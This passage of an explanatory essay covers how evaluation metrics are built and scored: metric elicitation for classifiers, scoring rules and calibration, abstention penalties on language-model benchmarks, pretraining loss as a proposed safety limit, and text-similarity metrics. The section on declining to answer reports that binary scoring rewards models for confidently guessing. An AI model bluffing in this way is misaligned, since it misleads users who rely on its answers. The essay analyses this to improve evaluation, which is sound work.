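score = (1 − c) × TP/N + c × TN/N

Here c is the cost ratio. Ranking models by this score is the same as ranking them by regret, because each additional true positive is one fewer missed case and each additional true negative is one fewer false alarm.

### From choices to weights

A test set has a fixed number of ill and healthy people, so the true positives and true negatives determine the false negatives and false positives. Each classifier is therefore a point on a graph with TP/N on one axis and TN/N on the other. In the screening example, model A is at (0.06, 0.88) and model B at (0.09, 0.78). Flagging everyone gives (0.10, 0) and flagging no one gives (0, 0.90). A perfect classifier would be at (0.10, 0.90), but no classifier can reach that point if some ill and healthy people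 look alike in the data.

The achievable points form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The set is convex because a hospital can mix classifiers at random. If it tosses a coin for each patient and uses A for heads and B for tails, its average result is (0.075, 0.83), halfway between the results for A and B.

For a given c, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and c determines its slope. The best achievable classifier for that c is the point where the highest-scoring line that still reaches the set touches its edge. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that people's probabilities of being ill are spread smoothly from 0 to 1. This makes the edge curved, so each c has a single best classifier, which changes when c changes. If many people had exactly the same probability, the edge would have a straight stretch and one metric could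 have many best classifiers. A gap in the probabilities would create a corner, where many metrics share one best classifier.

The best classifier for a given c flags everyone whose probability is at least c, so finding the doctor's favourite point on the edge also reveals her weights. To search the edge, Hiranandani and colleagues write the weights on true positives and true negatives as cos θ and sin θ. At θ = 0 only true positives count, at π/2 only true negatives count, and π/4 is accuracy. As θ increases, the doctor's own score for the matching classifier rises to a single peak and then falls. A binary search can find that peak:

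1. Divide the range of angles into four equal parts, and work out the best classifier for each of the five angles that mark them off.
2. Have the doctor compare each classifier with the next one, which takes four comparisons.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the peak, and repeat.

In the first round, the five classifiers have thresholds of 0%, 29%, 50%, 71% and 100%. A doctor with c = 0.1 prefers 29% to 50%, so the search continues between 0% and 50%. The next thresholds are 0%, 17%, 29%, 40% and 50%. She prefers 17% to 29%, so the search narrows to between 0% and 29%.

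The first range is π/2, or about 1.571 radians, and five halvings reduce it to about 0.049, using 20 comparisons. In a later thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) notes that three comparisons per round are enough, which reduces the total to at most 15. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, so ten more rounds make the answer about 1,000 times as precise. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate of growth.

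Narrowing the range to 0.05 radians is more useful for some doctors than for others. The range runs from about 0.95 to 1.05 false alarms per missed case when a doctor weights the two errors almost equally, but from about 7 to 12 when the ratio is around nine. If the final range starts at zero radians, it includes every ratio above 20, so screening programmes that put a very high priority on avoiding missed cases need more than five rounds.

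### Ratio metrics and wrong answers

F1 is not linear, because its denominator also depends on the classifier: F1 = 2TP / (TP − TN + N). But points with equal F1 still lie on a straight line, so the same search finds the best classifier and the slope of the line there. This isn't enough to recover the whole formula, so Hiranandani and colleagues add a second search for the worst classifier, on the opposite edge of the set. Each search leaves one weight undetermined, and a computer tries values for it until the two solutions agree. The second search doubles the number of comparisons. It also requires a doctor to choose between classifiers that flag the people least likely to be ill, and she probably couldn't take those questions seriously.

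People also make mistakes. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when the doctor's scores for two classifiers differ by less than some amount, and assume that she is right about all other pairs. They prove that the resulting error in the weights grows at most with the square root of that amount. The square root appears because scores barely change near the peak, so classifiers some distance apart can seem equally good. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes on pairs whose scores differ by more. One such mistake in the first round can make the search discard the half of the range that contains the right weights, and the search never returns to it.

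Limited data cause errors even when every answer is right. With a finite test set, the smooth edge becomes a series of steps, and the search can get stuck on one. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated users with known weights on two real datasets, aiming for a precision of 0.05 radians. Depending on the underlying model's settings, the search missed the true weights for 14% or 36% of the simulated users on a dataset with 19,020 cases, and for 43% or 64% on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases.

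### A trial with ten people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, then tried the method on real people. Their ten subjects were 25 to 28 years old and had studied at graduate level. Half knew nothing about machine learning, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. The subjects compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer. A flow chart and a bar chart showed the four counts per 100 patients. The search ran over thresholds from 0 to 1 instead of angles and stopped once the range was narrower than 0.05. Each subject then compared fifteen random pairs, without knowing that these tested the recovered metric.

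| Recovered weight c | False alarms per missed cancer | Subjects | Test choices predicted, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 13, 15 |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 13, 14, 14 |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 3 | 13, 15, 15 |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 13 |

The recovered metrics predicted 136 of the 150 choices, or 91%. Ali and colleagues note that they had no simpler method for comparison. The test was also probably easy. According to Hiranandani's thesis, the test pairs were random points around the result of pure guessing. If they were spread evenly in all directions, one classifier was better on both counts in about half of the pairs, and any sensible metric predicts those choices. Always picking the classifier that misses fewer cancers would agree with the ten recovered metrics on 84% to 99% of such pairs. The results therefore show that people's choices roughly fit a linear metric,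 but they provide little evidence about whether the search found the right weights.

The interviews afterwards are better evidence that people need some help. All ten subjects said that missing a cancer was the worse error, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers than to name a number, though this doesn't show that their comparisons were accurate, and some had trouble deciding when the numbers were close. One tried to minimise missed cancers unless there were very many false alarms, which suggests that the number of false alarms this subject would accept to avoid one missed cancer changes with the number of errors. A linear metric can't express that, although this subject's metric predicted all fifteen test choices.

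Some subjects struggled with the charts too, and were uncomfortable with questions such as how likely a new patient with cancer was to be labelled low risk, even though the charts contained the answer. Hiranandani describes an earlier survey of 102 people, which found that the terminology and layout of a confusion matrix confuse non-experts. Subjects also asked for information that the four counts leave out, such as the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Without it, each subject had to imagine how the errors would affect patients, so two people with the same values could give different answers because they imagined different treatments.

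### Costs and fairness

Adding terms to a metric lets it include more of what matters. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add features such as price and response time, and search for the weight of each term relative to accuracy on one class. Two classes and two extra features require three weights. Halving the search range ten times for each weight, with four comparisons per halving, takes 120 comparisons. The method recovered the right weights almost exactly, but only from simulated users who never made a mistake. The developer also has to know how much accuracy a cheaper or faster model would give up, because the method uses this to construct the pairs that users compare.

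Fairness needs a different kind of term. Suppose a hospital wants its model to find the same share of ill people in two groups. A linear penalty on the difference would reward it for pushing one group's recall below the other's. A squared penalty treats a gap in either direction as bad, and large gaps as disproportionately bad: a gap of 0.2 costs four times as much as a gap of 0.1. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, extend elicitation to metrics of this form:

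cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted squared gaps between groups

The method has to find the weights inside both terms and λ, which sets how much fairness matters relative to errors. A small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so a linear search works there. Hiranandani and colleagues run such searches around several points and combine the slopes to reconstruct the surface.

In simulations, the recovered metrics ranked real classifiers in almost exactly the order the simulated user would have chosen. The Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.99 on two datasets. For a standard metric that weighs all errors and all gaps equally, it was 0.38 and 0.50. But the simulated users' metrics had exactly the form the method assumes, and real people's metrics may not.

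The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. With two classes, two groups took 332 comparisons on average and five groups took 2,739. At ten seconds each, that is nearly an hour for two groups and more than seven hours for five. In many pairs, one group gets predictions no better than guessing, which makes it harder to answer as if the choice were real. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest assuming that some weights are equal, which reduces the number of comparisons but lets the developer decide part of the trade-off.

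### When the criteria aren't settled

All these methods assume that people know what they are trading off. Open-ended tasks, such as writing product descriptions, don't produce the four counts to compare, and people may not know their criteria until they have read some outputs. EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues published in 2024, can be used in such cases. According to *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a person gives a little feedback on some outputs, the tool proposes criteria based on it, and the person and a language model then refine the criteria together.

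When people change their criteria while grading, their early grades become unreliable. Suppose a shop manager approves ten product descriptions because they are lively. The eleventh is also lively but mentions a feature the product doesn't have, so she rejects it and any later description with an invented feature. Her first ten grades now follow a different standard from the rest. If she had fixed her criteria in advance, she would have left out the one that turned out to matter most. But if she lets them change, she should regrade the first ten before anyone uses her grades to build or test a metric.

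Comparing outputs in pairs is not always the best way to find out which trade-offs people want. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) asked 15 practitioners whether they preferred to assess outputs directly against criteria or to compare them in pairs. Seven preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairs, and four said it depends. Those who liked pairs found them easier when quality is hard to define, as with summaries. Others objected that a ranking gives only relative preferences and doesn't evaluate a response in any detail. Developers need that detail to know what to fix.

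### Building a metric from a few dozen grades

Ryan and colleagues try to recover the criteria from the grades themselves. Their method, AutoMetrics, starts from a description of the task and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback, such as a thumbs up or down, with no reasons given. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate criteria and scoring guides, called rubrics, and turns them into 17 AI judges.
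2. A search tool and a language model pick the 30 most relevant metrics from these judges and a bank of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression weights the 30 metrics by how closely they follow the human feedback, keeps the top five and fits the weights again. It then drops any generated judge whose weight is negative, since a criterion written to reward quality shouldn't count against it.
4. A report lists the chosen metrics and their weights for people to check.

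Ordinary regression is unreliable when there are nearly as many metrics as grades, because many sets of weights then fit the grades equally well. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, which in this case weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the grades. This method works with overlapping metrics, but it can still give weight to a metric that matches a few dozen grades by chance.

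They tested the method on five tasks with two language models as judges, and measured the Kendall correlation with human feedback. The alternatives included single existing metrics, an AI judge with the instructions that the human graders had received, and a model trained on the grades:

| Task | AutoMetrics with Qwen3-32B | Best alternative | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
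| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.272 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Code suggestions | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.353 | −0.034 | 0.223 |

AutoMetrics did best on all five tasks with Qwen3-32B, but with GPT-4o-mini it did best on only three, and its metric for travel plans was useless. Most of the gains with Qwen3-32B are small, and on four of the five tasks the confidence intervals overlap. The paper reports an improvement of up to 33.4%, but its figures for product descriptions, 0.382 and 0.272, give 40%. Even the good scores are modest. Without ties, a correlation of 0.32 means that a metric orders about 66% of pairs the way people do, compared with 50% for guessing.

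On the three datasets large enough to test how much feedback the method needs, performance levelled off at about 80 grades. With fewer, Ryan and colleagues recommend using only the generated judges, because some of the 48 existing metrics will match a small sample by chance. More grades from the same narrow source don't help much, since the metrics can then fit quirks of that data. A metric built with one language model works less well when another runs it, so a team that changes models should rebuild the metric. The regression treats all grades as if they followed one standard. If the shop manager changed her criteria halfway through 80 grades, it would fit a mixture of the old and new ones.

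### Whose trade-offs count

Every method described so far recovers the preferences of whoever answers its questions, and Hiranandani and colleagues don't settle who that should be. They mention an expert, a group of experts or all the users of a product, and warn that mistakes in eliciting fairness metrics could worsen harm to protected groups. In medicine, the people who answer may not be the ones who bear the consequences. A patient who has an unnecessary operation lives with its side effects, while a hospital may worry more about being blamed for a missed cancer.

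The ten subjects in the breast cancer study disagreed widely, even though they were similar in age and education. Models A and B in the screening example tie when a missed case counts as 3.3 false alarms, so eight of the subjects should choose B and two should choose A. Averaging the subjects' preferences gives different results depending on what is averaged. The mean of the ten recovered values of c corresponds to 5.5 false alarms per missed cancer, but the mean of the ten exchange rates is 10.5. Both averages favour B, but they would lead to different thresholds and therefore different operations. A hospital can check whether a disagreement affects its decision. If everyone's exchange rate were above 3.3, they would all choose B even if they disagreed about the exact number.

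For open-ended tasks, a team can test a metric against each person's preferences separately. *AD4EDU* (2026), a benchmark for spoken descriptions of the visual material in university lectures, does this with blind and low-vision raters. One of its metrics is an AI judge with a rubric. On pairs in which one description complies better with accessibility standards, the judge reached a decision 72% of the time and was right in 88.3% of those cases. Listeners may not prefer the more compliant description, so the benchmark also compares its metrics with each rater's choices on 400 pairs. A metric meant to reflect preferences should do better than chance for every rater. An average can hide a failure, because 60% agreement across two raters could mean 80% with one and 40% with the other, who usually prefers the description the metric rejects.

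## Scoring probabilities and admissions of ignorance

The ten subjects in the breast cancer study would accept from 1.8 to 31 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, so no single threshold suits them all. A model that gives probabilities lets each of them choose their own threshold. The developer then needs a way to score the probabilities, and some obvious methods reward people for reporting numbers they don't believe.

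Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. Her score is the absolute difference between the probability she states and the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If she honestly says 0.3, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0, it is 0.3, so she does better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

### The Brier score and log loss

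A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports her true belief. The two most common are the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the doctor believes p and says q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q = p. Saying 0.3 now gives her 0.21, and saying 0 gives her 0.30.

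Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened), where ln is the natural logarithm. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This falls as q rises towards p and increases beyond it, so reporting p again gives the lowest expected loss.

The Brier score and log loss penalize confident mistakes very differently. If a patient turns out to be ill, a model that gave her a 0.0001 probability of illness has a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than the 0.98 of a model that gave 0.01. Its log loss, however, is twice as high, at 9.2 compared with 4.6. Baygin and colleagues note that log loss becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that happens. One such case in a million makes the whole average infinite, so developers often limit probabilities to just short of 0 and 1, and the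 result then depends partly on the limits they choose.

### What the scores have to do with decisions

Both scores also measure regret, the cost of a model's errors at a given cost ratio c. Suppose a hospital flags everyone whose predicted probability of illness, s, is at least c. A healthy person is a false alarm, at a cost of c, for every cost ratio up to s, and these costs add up to s²/2. An ill person is a missed case, at a cost of 1 − c, for every cost ratio above s, and these costs add up to (1 − s)²/2. These totals are half the squared errors in the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average regret when every cost ratio between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Flores and colleagues state the two as equal, but the missing factor of 2 doesn't affect how models rank.

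Log loss adds up the same regrets with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01, so log loss is more sensitive to decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. It gives the same total weight to decisions where a missed case is as bad as 10 to 100 false alarms as to those where it is as bad as 1 to 10.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill. Model 1 gives everyone a 0.1 probability of being ill. Model 2 gives 0.6 to 150 people, 75 of whom are ill, and 0.02 to the other 850, 25 of whom are ill. Model 1's Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090. Model 2's squared errors sum to 39.0 in the high-risk group and 24.3 in the low-risk group, so its Brier score is 63.3 / 1,000 = 0.063. Log loss ranks the models in the same order, with 0.325 for model 1 and 0.222 for model 2.

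### Leaving out implausible costs

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) objected to this kind of averaging in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests or prediction models*. Half of the cost ratios that the Brier score averages over are above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case. No doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy for suspected cancer would weigh the two errors that way, yet those ratios can determine which model gets the better score. Assel and colleagues preferred net benefit at thresholds that doctors would consider, such as 5%, 10% and 20%.

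Flores and colleagues accept the complaint and average regret only between a and b, the lowest and highest cost ratios that doctors consider plausible. The calculation takes two ordinary Brier scores. The developer raises every probability below a to a and lowers every probability above b to b, and computes the Brier score. She then does the same with the outcomes in place of the probabilities, subtracts the second result from the first, and divides by 2(b − a). (The published formula again omits the 2.)

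In the example, this can reverse the ranking. Suppose missing a case is bad enough that the hospital's cost ratio is between 2% and 3%. Model 1's probability of 0.1 is above the whole range, so the hospital flags everyone and its average regret is 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225. Model 2 puts 850 people at 0.02, so the hospital clears them and misses 25 ill people, and its average regret is 0.0263. Model 2 leads to higher regret, even though it separates ill people from healthy people far better, because 2.9% of its low-risk group are ill, not the 2% it predicts.

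Bounding the score between 1.66% and 3% reversed the ranking of the breast cancer models for tamoxifen in the same way. Flores and colleagues also reran the comparisons that Assel and colleagues had used against the Brier score, and found that the bounded version ranked models much as net benefit at 5% does. That answers the objection, but someone still has to choose the interval. For the tamoxifen models, small changes to the bounds made no difference, but widening the interval far enough restored the original order. The bounded score also doesn't measure differences outside its range. With bounds of 2% and 3%, predicted probabilities of 10% and 90% get the same score, so a hospital that later changes its threshold has to evaluate its models again.

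### Calibration error

Many developers report calibration separately, usually alongside AUC-ROC, which doesn't measure it. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probabilities with the same AUC-ROC of 0.825 but calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope near 1 is right, a slope well above 1 means the probabilities are too moderate, and a slope well below 1 means they are too extreme.

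The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the developer sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, she takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of people who are ill. She then averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of people in it.

Model 1 has an ECE of 0 because it predicts a 10% chance of illness for every patient, and 10% are ill. Model 2 predicts 60% for a group that makes up 15% of patients, of whom 50% are ill, and 2% for the other 85%, of whom 2.9% are ill. Its ECE is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.0094 = 0.023. Model 1 therefore has the better ECE, even though its predictions give a hospital no information about which patients are ill. A doctor could get a perfect ECE without examining any patients, by looking up how common the disease is and reporting that number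 for everyone.

ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. With one bin for all 1,000 people, model 2's average prediction is 0.107 and its ECE drops to 0.007, because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The effect can be much larger. Suppose a model gives 0.49 to 50 people who are all ill and 0.51 to 50 people who are all healthy. Its ECE is 0.51 if a bin boundary falls at 0.5, but 0 if all 100 people share a bin.

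Small samples add a further distortion. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 50% for everyone in a bin of ten people, the observed share will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, just by chance. Finer bins reduce the cancelling but increase this chance error, because each bin has fewer people.

One proposed replacement uses bins with equal numbers of people, which avoids nearly empty bins but still leaves boundaries between them. Another, *smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023), uses no bins. It averages each prediction's error with those of its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight, so moving a prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the result only slightly. But model 1 would still get a perfect score, because smooth ECE measures only calibration, which is just part of what makes a probability useful.

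Flores and colleagues recommend splitting a proper score into two parts instead. Replacing each of model 2's probabilities with the share of people given that probability who were actually ill, 0.5 and 0.029, lowers its Brier score from 0.0633 to 0.0618. Poor calibration thus adds 0.0016 to the score. Model 2's ability to separate people who were ill from those who weren't lowers its score by 0.028 compared with model 1's 0.090, an effect about 18 times as large. Developers can't make this comparison from ECE and AUC-ROC alone, because the two are on different scales.

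When a model gives many different probabilities, an algorithm called pool adjacent violators replaces them. It merges neighbouring groups until the share of ill people never falls as the predicted risk rises. On the breast cancer data, a standard XGBoost model (a widely used method that combines many decision trees) had a lower AUC-ROC, at 0.574, than two logistic regression models, at 0.601 and 0.606. Its log loss was nevertheless only slightly lower, at 0.155 compared with 0.156, and according to the split, this was due to better calibration. Because the algorithm fits the test data, it also finds some miscalibration by chance in any small test set, so the sampling problem affects this method too.

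### When a model can decline to answer

Most language model benchmarks don't record probabilities. A model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring teaches models to bluff. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so the best strategy is always to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

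Their proposal is to take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and to state t in the instructions. A model that is correct with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 from answering, so it should decline. At 80% it expects 0.2 and should answer. The rule works like the hospital's threshold, since t is the confidence above which acting is worth the risk.

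Even a small penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI's post accompanying the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with t = 0.5 (1 point per error) | −4 | −51 |
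| Score with t = 0.75 (3 points per error) | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is more accurate by two percentage points, although it is wrong almost three times as often as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the other model ahead. However, the penalties in these scores were applied after the models had answered. Neither model was told to answer only above a certain confidence, and both might have declined more questions if they had been.

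AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The one-point penalty corresponds to t = 0.5, and final scores are scaled from −100 to 100. At launch, Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so declining every question would have earned a higher score than most models got.

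Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month with 13. It got just over half the questions right, far more than its rivals, but it gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining. Because a penalised score combines right and wrong answers in one number, a model that gets many questions right can score well even if it rarely declines the others. The separate shares of right, wrong and declined answers, as in the table above, are a better guide to whether a model declines instead of guessing.

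People can also disagree about the size of the penalty. A person looking for ideas may be happy with an answer that is 30% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose is not, so a single t gives one of them the wrong ranking. Choosing c for a hospital raises the same difficulty, and announcing t only makes the choice visible. Penalties can also distort what a test measures. The SAT, a US college admissions test, used to take off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices, so a blind guess was worth zero on average. Critics of such rules pointed out that cautious pupils left blank some questions they would probably have got right, so scores partly measured willingness to answer when unsure. The SAT dropped the penalty in 2016. A developer can change how readily a language model answers through further training, without changing the model's knowledge.

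Asking for a probability with each answer avoids having to fix t. The benchmark counts an answer as given whenever the model's stated confidence s is at least t. If the points are multiplied by 1 − t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 then gives (1 − (1 − s)²)/2 for a correct answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. The average over the test is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score of the stated confidences. The model does best by stating its true confidence, and each user can apply their own threshold afterwards. This helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and the Brier score will show if it can't.

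### Log loss as a measure of language models

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, so developers can compute its log loss on any text kept out of training, without writing questions or grading answers. For a model that has completed only the first stage of training, on a large body of text, they call this the pretraining loss.

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose that a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. Its average loss is 1.39, so its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability each time. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, which no model can reach on real text because people can continue a sentence in many ways.

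In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of OpenAI's models on part of the company's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model with the lowest loss.

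Pachocki argues that benchmarks become too easy within a few years, while loss has remained informative since before GPT-2. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a burst of discoveries about pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He therefore proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

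*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one.

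Whether that extrapolation holds depends on why the slope changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a similar explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ideas and unused computing power came into use at once. If so, some of the speed comes from catching up and won't last. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the curve. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so without a correction the loss would have fallen less than the models improved, and the slow years would look slower than they were.

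Differences between tokenisers also make it hard to compare models from different companies. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this, but the companies still need a common test text. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had access to OpenAI's test set, on which Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819. The choice of text also matters when comparing models from one company. OpenAI warns that its code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

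Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Developers go on to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems, and let them reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki for Anthropic with a comparison of loss and capability. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

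| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, yet they differ by 22 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity before further training, capability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold for them, particularly since a cap would push developers to put more effort into the other stages of training.

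The evidence that loss drives capability is also weaker than their correlation suggests. OpenAI's newer models generally have lower losses and greater abilities, but thezvi points out that nearly everything about AI models has improved over the same years. People also couldn't use the losses to predict which abilities would appear at each level. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would come near a loss of 0.76, and he doesn't name the abilities he expects near 0.70.

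Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the unpredictable part of OpenAI's code accounts for a loss of 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 covered 59% of the possible improvement. If it accounts for only 0.3, the same fall covered 33%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near this floor and each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence, so people could mistake a flattening loss curve for slowing progress.

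A low loss also doesn't make a model truthful, a caution that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind. Log loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and people often write things that are false. If most test-set pages that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact, the model with the lowest loss will give the myth a high probability.

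## Comparing generated text and images with human examples

Users mostly care about the text a language model generates, such as a translation or a summary, and log loss doesn't measure that. A sentence has many good translations, and exact match would reject all but one of them. Human graders could accept them all, but human grading is slow and expensive. Developers therefore compare each output with a human-written example, called a reference, and give partial credit for similarity.

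### Counting shared words

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2002. It has four steps:

1. List every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the output.
2. For each length, calculate precision, the share of these sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs there. Otherwise "the the the the" would get full marks for single words against any reference containing "the".
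3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions. If one of them is zero, the whole score is zero.
4. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. Without this brevity penalty, a model could get high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of.

Suppose the reference is "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", and for simplicity count only single words and pairs of adjacent words. One model writes "the patient is allergic to penicillin". All six of its words occur in the reference, as do four of its five pairs, so the geometric mean is √(1 × 0.8) = 0.894. The output is one word short, so the penalty is e^(1 − 7/6) = 0.846 and the score is 0.76. Another model writes "penicillin causes no allergy in this patient", which is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares two words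 with the reference and no pairs.

With sequences of up to four words, the dangerous translation would also score 0, because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference. Developers avoid most such zeros by adding up the counts over a whole test set before calculating precision. BLEU is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to judging single sentences. Several references per sentence also help, since a sequence can then match any of them.

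BLEU measures how much of the output is in the reference, but a summary can consist entirely of matching phrases and still omit the main finding. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of summary metrics that emphasise recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that studies disagree about which variant best matches human judgement.

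Both BLEU and basic ROUGE treat "allergic" and "allergy" as unrelated words. This is a bigger problem in languages where words take many endings. The metric chrF, from 2015, compares sequences of one to six characters instead, and combines precision and recall with more weight on recall. All these metrics rank the two translations in the wrong order:

| Metric | "the patient is allergic to penicillin" | "penicillin causes no allergy in this patient" |
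|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to two words) | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| chrF | 0.84 | 0.53 |

chrF gives the correct paraphrase much more credit than the others do. But the missing word "not" makes up only 3 of the reference's 35 letters, so leaving it out costs little.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore, from 2020, was an attempt to recognise paraphrases. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is used to measure their similarity. Each word in the reference is matched with the most similar word in the output, and the average of these similarities is recall. Matching each output word with the most similar reference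 word gives precision, and BERTScore usually means the F1 of the two.

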